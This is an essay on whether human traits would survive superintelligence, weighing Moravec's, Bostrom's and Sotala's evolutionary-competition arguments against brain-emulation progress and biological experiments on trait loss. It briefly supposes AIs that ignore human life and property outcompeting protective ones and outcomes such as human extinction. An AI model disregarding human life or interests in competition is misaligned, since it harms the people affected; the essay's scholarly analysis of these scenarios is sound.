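# Would human bodies, brains and personalities survive after superintelligence? The evolutionary-advantage argument and its critics

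## What would it mean for a human body, brain or personality to be preserved?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests that it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. No such mind exists in 2026. If one or many came to exist, they might keep some form of the human body, brain or personality, or do without all three, and writers have disagreed for decades about which to expect. The evolutionary-advantage argument, which the roboticist Hans Moravec put forward in the 1980s, borrows from evolutionary biology. According to this argument, a human trait will last only if it helps its bearer compete, and most human traits will stop doing so once the competitors are superintelligent. Critics doubt that competition will go on for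 ever, or that it strips away everything that brings no advantage. Some add that human wishes about what to preserve will change along the way.

Both sides talk about human traits "surviving", which can mean several different outcomes. The possible outcomes depend on where the superintelligence came from.

### Three routes to superintelligence

Engineers might build an AI by programming or training it, without using a particular human being as the starting point. Such a system has human traits only because its makers put them there or because it learned them from human material.

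They might instead begin with an upload (or brain emulation), a working computer copy of a particular person's brain. To turn it into a superintelligence, somebody would have to run it on faster hardware, set many copies to work together, or rewrite parts of it. Copying alone would not be enough because, as Chalmers points out, past a certain point, making a copy more exact does not make it cleverer.

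The remaining route is to enhance a living human step by step, through genes, drugs, surgery or implants. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) imagines how this might feel. A minor knee complaint clears up, difficult books start to make sense, and the person hears layers in music that they had never noticed. By their 170th birthday, they are inventing art forms and speaking a language in which people can share thoughts that no unenhanced human could have. Chalmers doubts that anyone could complete this process and keep a biological brain, because living tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may impose further limits. He expects enhancement around a biological core to be at best a first stage.

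An AI built from scratch has no human personality to lose, so the questions are whether anyone would give it human traits and whether ordinary people would go on living alongside it. Uploading and enhancement both start with a complete human personality, so the question is how much of it remains at the end. Chalmers expects systems of human origin to begin with roughly the basic values of their human sources, with some drift in less basic values. For instance, uploads that share the ordinary human wish to survive may value uploads more highly than non-uploaded people do.

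### From body to personality

In this debate, "brain" can mean the biological tissue, with its cells, blood and chemistry, or the tissue's functional organisation, which is the pattern in which its parts act on one another. Some other material might carry that pattern equally well. There are therefore four things to distinguish: the body, the brain tissue, its functional organisation and the personality. Personality here means a person's lasting dispositions, emotions, attachments and values, as distinct from the body or hardware that carries them.

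Suppose that Ana, a fifty-year-old nurse, decides to be uploaded. Technicians freeze her brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the record into a computer model of how those neurons behave. Chalmers calls this destructive uploading and notes a common view that it may be the first kind of uploading to become feasible. Ana's body and brain tissue are gone, but if the scan was good enough, her functional organisation survives, because for every neuron she had, a piece of software now responds to the same inputs with the same outputs. In that case, the upload also has her memories, her short temper and her love for her brother. Whether the upload is conscious, and whether it is Ana or only somebody very like her, depends on disputed theories of consciousness and personal identity.

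At first she lives in a simulated body with hands, a face and a heartbeat. After some years she finds it a nuisance and deletes it. She now has no body, not even a simulated one, but she still misses her brother and loses her temper over the same things. Then she starts to edit her emotions, removing grief, then irritation, then her attachment to her family. Most of the organisation copied from her brain is unchanged, and her medical knowledge and language run on the same circuits as before, but her brother would not recognise her.

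The losses could come in a different order. A person who stayed biological and took a drug with the same emotional effects would lose the personality but keep the body and nearly all the brain tissue. Chalmers also describes gradual uploading, in which tiny devices learn to imitate single neurons and replace them one by one. This person would lose the brain tissue but keep the body, and their behaviour wouldn't change at any step.

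A system can copy a personality's outward manner without any of the organisation behind it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their inner causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

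In a real nervous system, these layers may be harder to separate. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* covers a wiring map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of a fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. The researchers found that local circuits for the body parts involved often control what the fly does, rather than a single command centre in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a faithful emulation needs hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or the entire body. If it does, Ana might unintentionally alter her personality when she deletes her simulated body.

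### How near anyone is to an upload in 2026

Researchers have complete maps, called connectomes, of which neurons connect to which in several fruit fly brains. The newest covers the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. It is the largest whole-brain connectome so far, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

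A map of this kind is not yet a working brain. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), lists what it leaves out: the exact strength of each synapse (the junction between two neurons), the delay in transmission, and the electrical properties of each cell. Philip Shiu and colleagues worked around these gaps in 2024 with a deliberately crude model. They gave every neuron the same settings and calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis, as a real fly does when it touches something sweet. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others, the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука reports in *Можно ли запустить мозг по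 карте его связей?* (2026).

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect walking, cleaning its head and feeding. The brain model came from the 2024 work. Eon added a link to a simulated body, which it had not released when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. Hobbyists produced another wave of virtual flies in September, but Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. One fly that seemed to play a rhythm game had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw.

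Human brains are much further off. The largest piece mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it, out of some 16,000 identified cells. No one has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Such recordings matter because nobody can yet reliably work out how a brain behaves from its wiring alone.

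Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper, though. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading for a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' essay *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a way to produce the whole map for $100 million in about five years. The essay also predicts that a human brain will likely run on a computer within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. The two estimates are not independent, because the essayist and an Allen Institute scientist both worked on the 2025 emulation report.

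Even a brain emulation that met the field's own standard would not settle Ana's case. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by features such as the accuracy of the wiring and the variety of cell types, but they warn that a model can meet this definition without being faithful to the original. They leave aside whether personality would be preserved.

AI built from scratch is already a mass-market product, well ahead of brain emulation, which has not clearly been achieved even for a fly. Chalmers thought in 2010 that research not based on humans might well reach superhuman intelligence first. The Asimov Press essayist took up emulation partly in the hope that copying human thought into AI would make AI safer, but is now less sure of that because AI is advancing so fast. If AI built from scratch stays ahead, the first superintelligence will have no human personality to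 preserve, and any uploads will come after it.

### Who or what survives

People who ask whether humanity would survive superintelligence may mean any of three things. The first is whether unmodified humans would survive, living beside minds far greater than their own. The second is whether the superintelligence itself would have human traits, such as humour, grief or a body with a face. The third is whether particular individuals would survive, including themselves and their children.

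Any of these could happen without the others. A superintelligence with no body, no feelings and nothing else human about it might look after a reserve where billions of ordinary people fall in love, quarrel and die at ninety. In another future, every human is dead, but the machines that learned from human writing still joke and mourn. A woman might also enhance herself for a thousand years, remembering each year in the next. She may well have survived even if she has lost her human traits, including all the tastes and attachments she began with.

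Chalmers divides the possible outcomes for humans into extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Unmodified people would still exist under isolation or inferiority, but he likes neither option, and he suspects that inferiority may prove unworkable because the artificial systems would think so much faster. He prefers integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, and accepts that they would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to keep pace with nonbiological minds. That may be acceptable to a reader who cares most about individuals, but it would not preserve human bodies.

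### Forecast and evaluation

Whether a human trait will survive doesn't determine whether it is worth keeping. Bostrom separates these questions when he sorts the objections to posthuman life, by which he means life with health, intellect or emotional capacities far beyond today's human maximum. The objections that it is impossible, would cost too much or would harm society are empirical claims. The objections that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that people living now could not benefit from becoming posthuman, are claims about value, which engineering could not settle.

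Whether it would be good or bad for machines to replace all humans also depends on the point of view. Chalmers observes that it would plausibly be bad for us and for those we care about, but that someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could argue that it would be good from a neutral point of view.

People's stated preferences are an unreliable guide to what they would choose. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Later in the same survey, 64% said that reaching such an age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without tobacco, alcohol or stress.

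A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else. Money is the standard example of instrumental value. It usually makes a life go better, but, as Bostrom remarks, it can also get its owner robbed and murdered. Friendship may have both kinds of value, so it could still be worth having in a world where friends were no longer useful to one another.

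The forecast also relies on the terms selection, fitness and singleton. Selection is the process by which types that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up more of a population. Fitness is how fast a type grows or is copied in a given environment, compared with its rivals. If firms order twice as many copies of one upload as of another, the popular one is fitter in that market, even if it is unhappy or unkind. Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making power at the top and no rival able to challenge it. A singleton would end selection between competing powers, so the fate of human traits would depend far more on what that one power wanted.

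## What is the evolutionary-advantage argument?

If no singleton forms, many powers will keep competing for energy, matter and computing time. Moravec analyzed how that competition would affect uploads. Bostrom then described two ways it could remove what people value in a mind, and the writer Kaj Sotala extended the idea to every limit that keeps people human.

### Moravec's market in computing time

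In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines that intelligent machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Programs that do chess, mathematics or business have become at least as clever as people, and they live on the network beside uploads with simulated bodies. All residents have to work to buy the essentials of life, which are memory space and computing cycles. Some convert raw matter into more computer, some invent faster ways to compute, and others act as banks or take a commission for arranging deals. A resident that can't earn its upkeep shrinks and disappears, or merges with another. Moravec thinks the closest parallel today is how companies grow, split and fail.

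The uploads have simulated bodies because a human mind does badly without senses. Moravec cites sensory deprivation tanks, where a person floats in the dark in water at body temperature and begins to hallucinate after about twelve hours. A chess program doesn't need senses because it works on a compact mathematical description of the position. Any picture of a board is for the human player.

An upload that keeps up the illusion of having a body does all its business more slowly. Suppose Ana, the nurse who became an upload, now earns her living by checking accounts. Software has to turn the figures into something she can see and handle, perhaps piles of coins, and her copied mind then has to turn the coins back into abstract quantities. She has to pay for the computing time both steps take, an expense an AI avoids by reading the numbers directly. Moravec compares such an upload to someone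 in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

Ana therefore has a strong incentive to streamline herself. She begins by replacing her simulated body and the parts of her mind that interpret sense data with a simpler program that produces roughly the same effect in her consciousness. She still sees colours and faces, but the computer no longer works out details she wouldn't have noticed. She costs less to run but is still at a disadvantage, because the AIs think in ways that suit the work. She buys programs from them to replace more and more of her innermost mental processes, until no trace of a human body remains in the way she thinks. Moravec thinks the resulting mind might be wonderful in its clarity and breadth, but that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

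He allows that human traits might last in some cases because somebody richer took an interest in them. A few uploads might find a niche making human-style art. The superminds might also occasionally remember the human past in such detail that the remembered people would be alive again inside the simulation. This would take very little energy.

Moravec doesn't discuss what would happen to Ana's love for her brother. A program that made her quicker at accounts might not change that love. To show that competition would remove her personality as well as her body, he would have to explain why affection itself is a handicap at work.

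### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom offered possible reasons in 2004, in two scenarios that *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) quotes. In one, the mindless outsourcers, people hand over their thinking one job at a time. Someone who can buy arithmetic from a company whenever the accounts are due doesn't need to know any. The same person might hire a language program to put their thoughts into words, and an executive program to examine their goals and make their personal decisions. Each purchase is reasonable, but the programs are not conscious, so a person who has outsourced everything has no experience left.

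In the "all work and no fun" scenario, the workers may still be conscious. Once minds run on computers, copying them could be much faster than having children, and the minds that can get and keep the most hardware will leave the most copies. Bostrom calls conscious agents eudaemonic if they pursue activities such as humour, love, dancing, parenting and sport for their own sake. A taste for these activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help an uploaded mind get itself copied. The fittest worker might work without a break at intense, repetitive tasks that improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

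Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, considers how such a worker would feel. Its owners could adjust its mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, and those who wanted the highest return would pick whichever mood made it most productive. Its surroundings would therefore be a poor guide to its happiness. The fact that most people today say they are quite happy or very happy is also weak evidence. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors because it advertised good health and good standing in the group, whereas an employer of uploads might get better results from a sullen or anxious worker who avoids mistakes.

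Bostrom also thinks that joyful eagerness could turn out to be the most productive state in most jobs, in which case an economy of uploads might be close to paradise. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that even poor uploads would have no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and could live in what we would call luxury. Another reader objected that uploads who cared about luxury would lose out to those who ignored it and concentrated on the job. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious.

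Bostrom adds that in the longer run pleasure and pain might disappear, because an advanced AI might work better with an explicit representation of its goals. Consciousness might disappear too. Engineers could replace uploads with AIs built from scratch, or the uploads could modify themselves until little of the human design remained.

Bostrom presents these scenarios as possible without predicting them. After describing the anxious workforce, he writes that he is not claiming this is so, only that "we do not know that it is not so", and he repeats the caution after a grimmer picture of endless work. He is challenging the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so before, and he needs only a believable counterexample to undermine it. Anyone who forecasts that human traits *will* disappear has to show much more, including that joyless workers would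 outperform happy ones.

### Sotala's constraints

Sotala starts from the premise that humans occupy a narrow region of the space of possible minds, and that various constraints keep them there. For example, people cannot edit their desires, merge with one another or copy their most skilled workers. Sotala argues that basic human values are adaptive because of these constraints, and that they may stop being adaptive once technology removes them. He compares this to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman supplied viral RNA with everything it needed to copy itself, and the RNA lost most of its length.

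He lists six constraints, in roughly increasing order of severity. People do not know the perfect strategy for getting what they want, and would lack the willpower to follow it. If they had both the strategy and the willpower, there would be one reasonable action in every situation, and they might feel that they no longer had free will. People also have separate minds. A large group with direct links between their brains and a way to copy memories could join into one mass of consciousness and coordinate better than any group of individuals. The next constraint is that people cannot edit their desires. If they could, they might turn up their happiness a little on a bad day, then a little more, until they were permanently satisfied and did nothing else.

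The fourth constraint is that nobody can yet build a superintelligent AI. Sotala fears that AIs that ignored human life and property would outcompete AIs designed to protect them. The remaining two constraints come from Bostrom's scenarios: people cannot outsource all their thinking, and employers cannot copy their best workers.

Sotala's version does not depend on uploading or any other single invention. He thinks a mind freed from one constraint might still be recognisable as something that was once human, but not if it were freed from enough of them. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one member asked what was so bad about gradually replacing a brain with something like an upload. Sotala replied that this would not be particularly bad, since it would leave most of the constraints in place. He was more worried about replicators that cared only about copying themselves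 and might not even be conscious.

He is much more confident than Bostrom. He thinks it "seems inevitable" that evolutionary pressure would favour minds very different from what most of us would value as human, doubts that a singleton would prevent this, and expects humanity to vanish eventually, possibly within his lifetime. The essay better supports the weaker claim that this could happen. Removing a constraint makes new kinds of mind possible, but it doesn't follow that the fittest of them will lack humour or love. That depends on how the evolutionary advantages of those traits compare with their disadvantages.

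### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out a numbered argument, but the competitive part of their case depends on roughly the following premises, each of which could be false for a different reason.

1. Minds vary in their human traits. Some uploads keep a simulated body, for example, and others do without. If every capable mind had a certain trait, no rival could gain by lacking it. Consciousness may be a trait of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, describes the fear that competition will treat consciousness like a holiday, as time that an efficient worker can do without. But he considers it an open question whether any sophisticated mind that models itself and the world is conscious anyway. If it is, an unconscious rival of equal ability cannot exist.

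2. Variants are copied, and copies resemble their originals. If a law required every new mind to start from the same human template, a streamlined upload might get rich, but its successors would not inherit its streamlining and the type would not spread.

3. Human traits cost resources. A simulated body takes computing time, and a worker who stops to play produces less that day. If a trait cost nothing, rivals without it would have no edge. It might still disappear by chance, as a surname can, but competition would not push it out.

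4. The traits no longer repay their costs. If affection and play still bring in more than they cost, competition will preserve them. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, given in December 2025, argues that human values came out of fierce competition in the first place, because a group that cooperates is stronger than individuals who fight one another. He thinks competing AIs might develop similar values for the same reason. One commenter on the talk accepted that machines could have working counterparts of trust and affection, but saw no good reason to expect that these would extend to humans, or that the machines would feel anything.

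5. Competition continues for long enough. If it stopped early, perhaps because a singleton formed, costly traits might still be common. If it stopped late, there might be none left to keep.

6. Nothing protects the traits. A law could reserve hardware for uploads with bodies, or a rich patron could pay for it. People might also protect themselves by owning the workers. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. Parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at fighting, and the children don't have to fight either. In the same way, a human who could never hold a job might live on what their AIs earned, and keep any traits they could afford.

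If all six premises hold, minds with human traits become a smaller and smaller share of the population, but they do not necessarily die out. Suppose that a thousand uploads with simulated bodies double in number every two years, and a thousand without bodies double every year. After twenty years, the uploads with bodies make up about 0.1% of the total, but their number has grown about a thousandfold, to more than a million.

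They disappear only if something else also happens, such as hardware coming to cost more than an upload with a body can earn. Moravec includes this step, since residents of his network who cannot cover their upkeep shrink and vanish. Bostrom discusses a *Malthusian* economy, where the population grows until typical incomes barely cover survival. In a less crowded economy, eudaemonic agents might be a tiny minority and still live well. That might satisfy somebody who only wants such lives to continue, though anyone who wants most of the future's resources to go to them would count it as a defeat.

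### Selection and design

The six premises describe how selection would remove a trait even if nobody wanted it gone. Ana may love her simulated body and refuse to give it up, while rivals without bodies outgrow her and bid up the price of hardware until she cannot afford it. The trait then disappears along with the minds that have it.

The same writers also describe a process that works by design, in which an agent that can rewrite itself examines its own traits and deletes the useless ones. It could do this in an afternoon, without rivals, copies or any variation in the population. But the agent must care more about the resources it would save than about the trait. If it values humour for its own sake, it has a reason to keep its sense of humour even when the jokes achieve nothing else.

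The idea of redesigning humans is older than computers. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the scientist J. D. Bernal proposed transforming humanity into one or more new species, and remarked that the process would itself depart from the methods of evolution. He gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

*Will Robots Wake Up?*, an extract published by Orbiter from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, gives a modern example concerning consciousness. It compares a superintelligence to an experienced driver on a familiar road, who needs little conscious attention. A superintelligence might have mastered so much that nothing required slow, deliberate focus, and consciousness could then become outmoded. This argument doesn't require a competitor, but it does assume that a superintelligence would run out of new problems, which seems less likely if it had rivals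 as clever as itself.

Writers often don't separate selection from design. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* at least mentions both, describing a future in which humans die out partly by turning themselves into machines and partly by losing an evolutionary competition with machines. Within a few paragraphs, Moravec moves from selection, in which residents who earn too little disappear, to design, in which uploads feel tempted to replace parts of their minds. Sotala says it will be increasingly tempting to drop whatever the loosened constraints have made unnecessary, and adds, "If you don't do it, then someone else will."

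But selection can work against the changes people are tempted to make, as Sotala's own example of editable desires shows. A person who could choose any state of mind might choose permanent bliss and do only the minimum needed to stay alive. That person would earn little and make few copies of themselves. If self-editing drew most people towards bliss, the few who resisted would come to dominate the economy, and they might be people who had kept an ordinary capacity for boredom and worry.

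Competition can also give uploads a reason to redesign themselves. Ana might prefer to keep her body but delete it to avoid going broke. If all the other uploads feel as she does, they are in an arms race that none of them wants, and they would all be better off if they agreed to keep their bodies. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced agents could coordinate to escape many such races. Agreement is much harder to reach with rivals who never wanted bodies and would gain if Ana kept hers.

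The distinction also affects how much weight to give to human attachment. One commenter on Sotala's essay argued that people are very attached to the human form and would not give up something like their eyesight to save a few calories a day. This is a good reply to the design version, at least for people who feel that way and control their own redesign, but it does not answer the selection version. If blindness saved resources and had no drawbacks, families that accepted it would slowly outgrow families that refused, however much the latter valued their sight. The speed would depend on the size of the saving and the time between generations.

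## How quickly does selection remove a trait that has stopped paying for itself?

Biologists have watched useless genes disappear from viruses and bacteria in the laboratory, and have measured how much energy eyes use in a fish whose relatives live in the dark. Sotala uses the virus and fish examples as models for what technology could do to people. Selection can remove a trait that no longer helps, but biologists have also found useless traits that lasted for tens of thousands of generations.

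### Viral RNA in a test tube

Sotala's main example comes from Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman's *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967). They studied Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes on a strand of RNA. Inside a bacterium, the strand needs genes for the virus's protein coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the test tube, they supplied finished replicase and the building blocks of RNA, so a strand could multiply without those genes.

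Mills and colleagues let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, moved a small sample into a fresh tube and started again, making 74 transfers in all. They later cut the time in each tube to five minutes, which favoured the strands that finished copying first. Shorter strands take less time to copy. After the fourth transfer, the tubes yielded no more RNA capable of producing infectious virus. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and produced new strands 15 times as fast as the original. Its shorter length explains roughly a sixfold gain, and the rest came from faster synthesis. Mills and colleagues suggest that the strand had also become better at interacting with the enzyme.

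Sotala gives different figures, with 4,500 bases (the units of the RNA chain) reduced to 220 in 74 generations. But Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put the 1967 strand at 550 bases out of an original 3,600. *Viruses and Evolution*, a review, gives the modern figure of 4,217 bases for the full genome and repeats the claim of 218 bases after 74 generations. The shorter strand probably comes from later experiments, which writers have conflated with the first one.

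Each of the 74 transfers covered several generations. The researchers moved 0.02 ml out of every 0.25 ml, so the RNA had to double between three and four times in each tube to keep up its numbers. That makes about 270 generations over the whole experiment.

The corrected loss is still drastic, but the conditions favoured it. The replicase makes many copying errors, and *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report, says this high mutation rate fuelled the change. The environment was also uniform, and only the speed of copying mattered. Even then, the RNA could not lose everything. It kept the sequence that the replicase recognises, as *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* notes, and random fragments of the virus could not complete the copying process.

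Under other conditions, RNA adapted without shrinking. When Levisohn and Spiegelman made one of the building blocks scarce, they obtained a variant that was about as long as an earlier one but doubled in 1.16 minutes rather than 1.81 in the same mixture. LabOnline's *Experimental RNA molecule follows Darwinian evolution* (2022) reports that University of Tokyo researchers produced an RNA that diversified and became more complex as it replicated.

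The 1967 strand is therefore a good model for a mind only when somebody else supplies whatever the mind gives up, as with the mindless outsourcers in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), who buy their thinking from others. The strand is a poorer model for a mind that has to cope with changing work and unreliable suppliers.

### Eyes in a dark cave

The Mexican tetra is a fish with a sighted form in rivers and a blind form in caves. To estimate how much energy the blind form saves, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, measured how much the eyes and the visual part of the brain use. They kept these organs alive in artificial spinal fluid and recorded their oxygen use, Gizmodo reports. Vision accounted for 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish but 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain make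 up a smaller share of its body.

The cave fish also save energy in less visible ways. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) compared cave and river fish swimming at a fixed speed. River fish use more oxygen during the day and keep this rhythm even in constant darkness. Cave fish have no such rhythm, which saves them 27% of the energy that river fish use in their natural cycle of light and dark.

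However, a 15% saving in energy does not necessarily give a fish a 15% advantage in reproduction. If it has plenty to eat, it might have no extra offspring. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, a 2023 review, points out that few researchers have checked whether food is scarce in the tetra's caves. Charles Breder, perhaps the most experienced observer of the fish there, doubted that food was scarce. Conditions may have been harsher when the fish first arrived.

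The energy explanation may not apply to every blind cave fish. One South American species senses its surroundings with an electric field, and generating such a field can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that a fish that uses so much energy must have enough food, so its eyes probably disappeared through neutral mutations, which damaged the eyes without harming the fish in the dark and sometimes spread by chance.

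Eyes might also disappear as a side effect of selection for a useful trait. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* connects eye loss in the tetra to a feeding behaviour and the sense organs that support it. But in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) bred river fish with cave fish, compared young hybrids with different eye sizes, and found that smaller eyes did not help them catch prey in the dark.

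Sotala says that a fish in a dark cave will lose its sight "over a few thousand years at most", but cites no evidence for this figure. *Expression of extraocular opsin genes and light-dependent basal activity of blind cavefish* estimates that the blind cave tetra has lived in darkness for 20,000 years or more, though its eyes may have disappeared in less time. Several of its genes for light-sensitive proteins outside the eye are still active.

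### Ribose and the abilities that bacteria kept

Bacteria allow better measurements because researchers know when the environment changed. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began a long-term experiment with 12 populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population to a fresh flask, where glucose is the only food that the original bacteria could use. The populations go through six to seven generations a day.

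The original bacteria could also live on ribose, another sugar. All 12 populations lost this ability within 2,000 generations, or about ten months (Cooper 2000, *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*). Cooper put bacteria that had lost the ability into competition with their immediate ancestors and found that the loss brought a small benefit. *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* puts the benefit at about 1–2%, compared with 5–8% for two other early mutations.

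The small benefit of losing the ribose genes was only part of the reason the loss spread. A mobile piece of DNA sits next to these genes, and when a second copy lands among them, the cell can accidentally delete everything in between. This happened so often that the deletion kept reappearing in every population. Cooper concludes that the deletion also spread because it occurred in cells with more beneficial mutations, whose descendants inherited both.

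Losses this complete were unusual. Cooper tested the bacteria on 93 substances after 10,000 generations. On average they could use fewer than their ancestors, but they had rarely lost all ability to use a particular one. He thought most of the decline was a side effect of adapting to glucose, because it came early, when the bacteria were improving fastest.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured growth rather than respiration, which the earlier test had recorded, and reached a different conclusion. When they repeated the respiration test, the bacteria appeared to have become worse even at using glucose, on which they had been improving for decades. When they measured growth after 20,000 generations, they found 165 cases in which bacteria grew faster than their ancestors on a given food and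 99 in which bacteria grew more slowly.

After 50,000 generations on glucose, or some 20 years, the bacteria showed 167 declines and 119 improvements on alternative foods. Most of the damage was in populations with faulty DNA repair, which mutate about 100 times as fast as normal. Five of the seven strains with this fault had become worse on almost every alternative food. Strains with normal repair still showed more improvements than declines.

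### Why unused traits persist

When a trait stops affecting survival or reproduction, biologists say it is under relaxed selection. If the trait does almost no harm, selection does little to remove it, and it lasts until mutations break it. The bacteria with normal DNA repair suggest how slow this can be. The loss also depends on chance, because a mutation must first damage a gene behind the trait and then spread.

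A useless trait can also share its machinery with a useful one. Some mutations that improve the uptake of glucose in *E. coli* also improve growth on other sugars that enter the cell by the same route. An unused ability can therefore get better while selection acts on something else. Shared machinery can also mean that losing one trait wastes energy. River tetras adjust their colour to their surroundings by sight. According to *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus*, when early cave fish became blind, their bodies probably released a pigment hormone constantly and made more pigment than before, wasting energy in a way that selection then had to correct separately.

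Sometimes a trait that looks useless still has a use. Lenski's bacteria get only glucose from the researchers, but they excrete acetate and later feed on it. Leiby and Marx found the strongest and most widespread improvement on acetate. Someone who knew only the ingredients of the growth medium would have expected the ability to use acetate to decay. A forecast that some part of human psychology will have no use could be wrong for a similar reason.

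The environment also affects how much a population can lose without harm. Laboratory flasks are much simpler than natural environments, where food and stresses vary from place to place and over time. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* explains that this simplicity favours mutations that switch off superfluous genes. Cooper similarly suggests that streamlining as dramatic as the viral RNA's may be quite unusual in nature.

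### Calculating the decline

Suppose a population contains people or uploads who keep a costly trait and rivals who do without it. The rivals grow at a rate *g* a year, and the trait-keepers at *g* − *s*, where *s* is the yearly handicap. With continuous growth, the two groups after *t* years are:

- trait-keepers: K(t) = K(0) × e^((g − s)t)
- rivals: R(t) = R(0) × e^(gt)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the trait-keepers' odds, which are their share of the population divided by everyone else's share:

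K(t) / R(t) = [K(0) / R(0)] × e^(−st)

Because the general growth rate *g* cancels out, the odds shrink by the factor e^(−st) whether the economy is booming or stagnant. That factor depends only on the handicap *s* and the time *t*.

If the trait-keepers fall from 99% of the population to 1%, their odds fall from 99:1 to 1:99, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the decline takes about 9.19/*s* years, which is about 920 years if *s* is 1% and about 92 years if *s* is 10%.

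The decline is hard to notice at first. With a 1% handicap, the share of the population that keeps the trait takes about 240 years to fall from 99% to 90%, and then about 440 years to fall from 90% to 10%. People who lived through the first two centuries might conclude that the trait was safe.

The trait-keepers may still be growing in number, as the uploads with simulated bodies did. If the rivals grow by 3% a year and the handicap is one percentage point, the trait-keepers grow by 2% a year. After a century, their number has grown more than sevenfold, while their share has fallen from 99% to about 97%. They would start to shrink only if the rivals' growth fell below 1%.

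The same formula helps explain the ribose result. Biologists usually express the fitness of these bacteria as a ratio of growth rates, so a 1% advantage is a difference of about 0.7% per generation. A mutant that starts as one cell in a million would need about 2,700 generations to reach 99% of the population with a 1% advantage, and about 1,300 with a 2% advantage. Since all 12 populations had lost the ability to use ribose by generation 2,000, it makes sense that frequent deletions and more valuable mutations sped up the loss.

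The speed of selection depends heavily on generation time. If a trait reduces its carriers' reproduction by 1% per generation, and a generation lasts 25 years, the trait takes about 23,000 years to fall from 99% of the population to 1%. Bostrom suggests that uploads could double in number in days or less. If they doubled daily and the trait slowed their growth by 1%, the same decline would take under four years. Hardware could not keep up with that many doublings, and Bostrom expects scarce resources to stop such growth quickly. After that, the speed of selection would depend on how often hardware passed from one upload to another.

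The model also assumes that *s* stays constant, but in one of Lenski's populations it changes with how common each type is. One type grows fast on glucose, but its cells often burst. A slower type feeds on the remains and does well when it is rare, because there are plenty of remains for each cell. The two have lived together for more than 40,000 generations. If people with human traits became more valuable as they became rarer, their share could level off in the same way.

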